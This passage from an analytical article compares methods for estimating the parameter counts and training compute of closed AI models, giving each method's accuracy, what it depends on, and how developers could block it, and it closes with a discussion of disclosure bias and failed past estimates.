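| Route | What it measures | Error in tests | What it needs from the developer | How the developer can close it |
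|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and press reports | Whatever the source knows | None if genuine, unlimited if not | Someone with access | Better security |
| Chips, time and power | Training compute | Up to 3x with good inputs, 10x or more without | Statements about chips and training time | Say nothing about the run |
| Benchmark scores | Training compute, or size within a known family | 2.2x on average for compute | Access to the model | Very hard while selling it |
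| Speed and price | Active parameters, or total size with more assumptions | 1.2x on one dense model, untested on closed ones | A typical serving setup and margin | Change chips, batch size or price |
| API probabilities | Width | Exact or nearly so | Detailed probabilities | Restrict the API |
| Obscure facts | Total parameters | 1.5x median, occasionally above 10x | A model that answers instead of refusing | Train it to refuse |
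| Famous texts | A lower bound on total parameters | 11–86% of true size for MoE models | Unrestricted recall | Suppress recall of the texts |

The API method was the most accurate and the easiest to block, as Google's and OpenAI's restrictions showed. Developers would find it much harder to stop people from asking factual questions or running benchmarks, because those are ordinary uses of the product. They can still spoil such tests without meaning to. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to admit ignorance for its customers' benefit, but this also made Claude harder to measure.

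The hardware route depends most on what the developer discloses. xAI's statements supported an estimate for Grok 3 that Epoch AI labels high-precision, while GPT-5 has no published compute estimate of that kind. Satellite images and permits would still show a developer's data centres if it disclosed nothing more, but they can't show which model was training there.

Li suggests combining his estimates with evidence from speed and price, which could narrow the range because the two methods have different sources of error. In an MoE model, however, speed depends heavily on active parameters, while the number of memorised facts depends heavily on total parameters. A model can be slow with few memorised facts or fast with many, so disagreement between the methods may just mean that the model has many experts.

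### The developers that disclose

The models in the first table are there because their figures became public, which happened for particular reasons. OpenAI let researchers publish the widths of models it was about to retire, Musk likes to discuss Grok publicly, and DeepSeek releases its weights. Nobody has been able to make the same comparison for GPT-5.5 or the current Claude models, whose sizes people most want to know, because their developers keep the figures private.

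This matters most for the knowledge test, because refusals are a problem for it. On the hardest three tiers, GPT-5 Mini and Nano refuse 96–97% of the questions they don't answer correctly, so an error of 1.4x on Grok is weak evidence of how large the error is on models that refuse this often.

Whether a company discloses a model's architecture could also depend on the architecture itself. A company has more reason to hide an unusually efficient architecture, and a method calibrated on ordinary architectures would give wrong estimates for an unusual one. DeepSeek-V3 revealed this weakness in Erdil's approach only because DeepSeek had published the design.

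People also forget failed estimates more easily than successful ones. Few still cite the calculation that GPT-4 had 17 trillion parameters, and Singh withdrew the preprint that put GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion. The table omits both estimates because OpenAI has never published the true figures.
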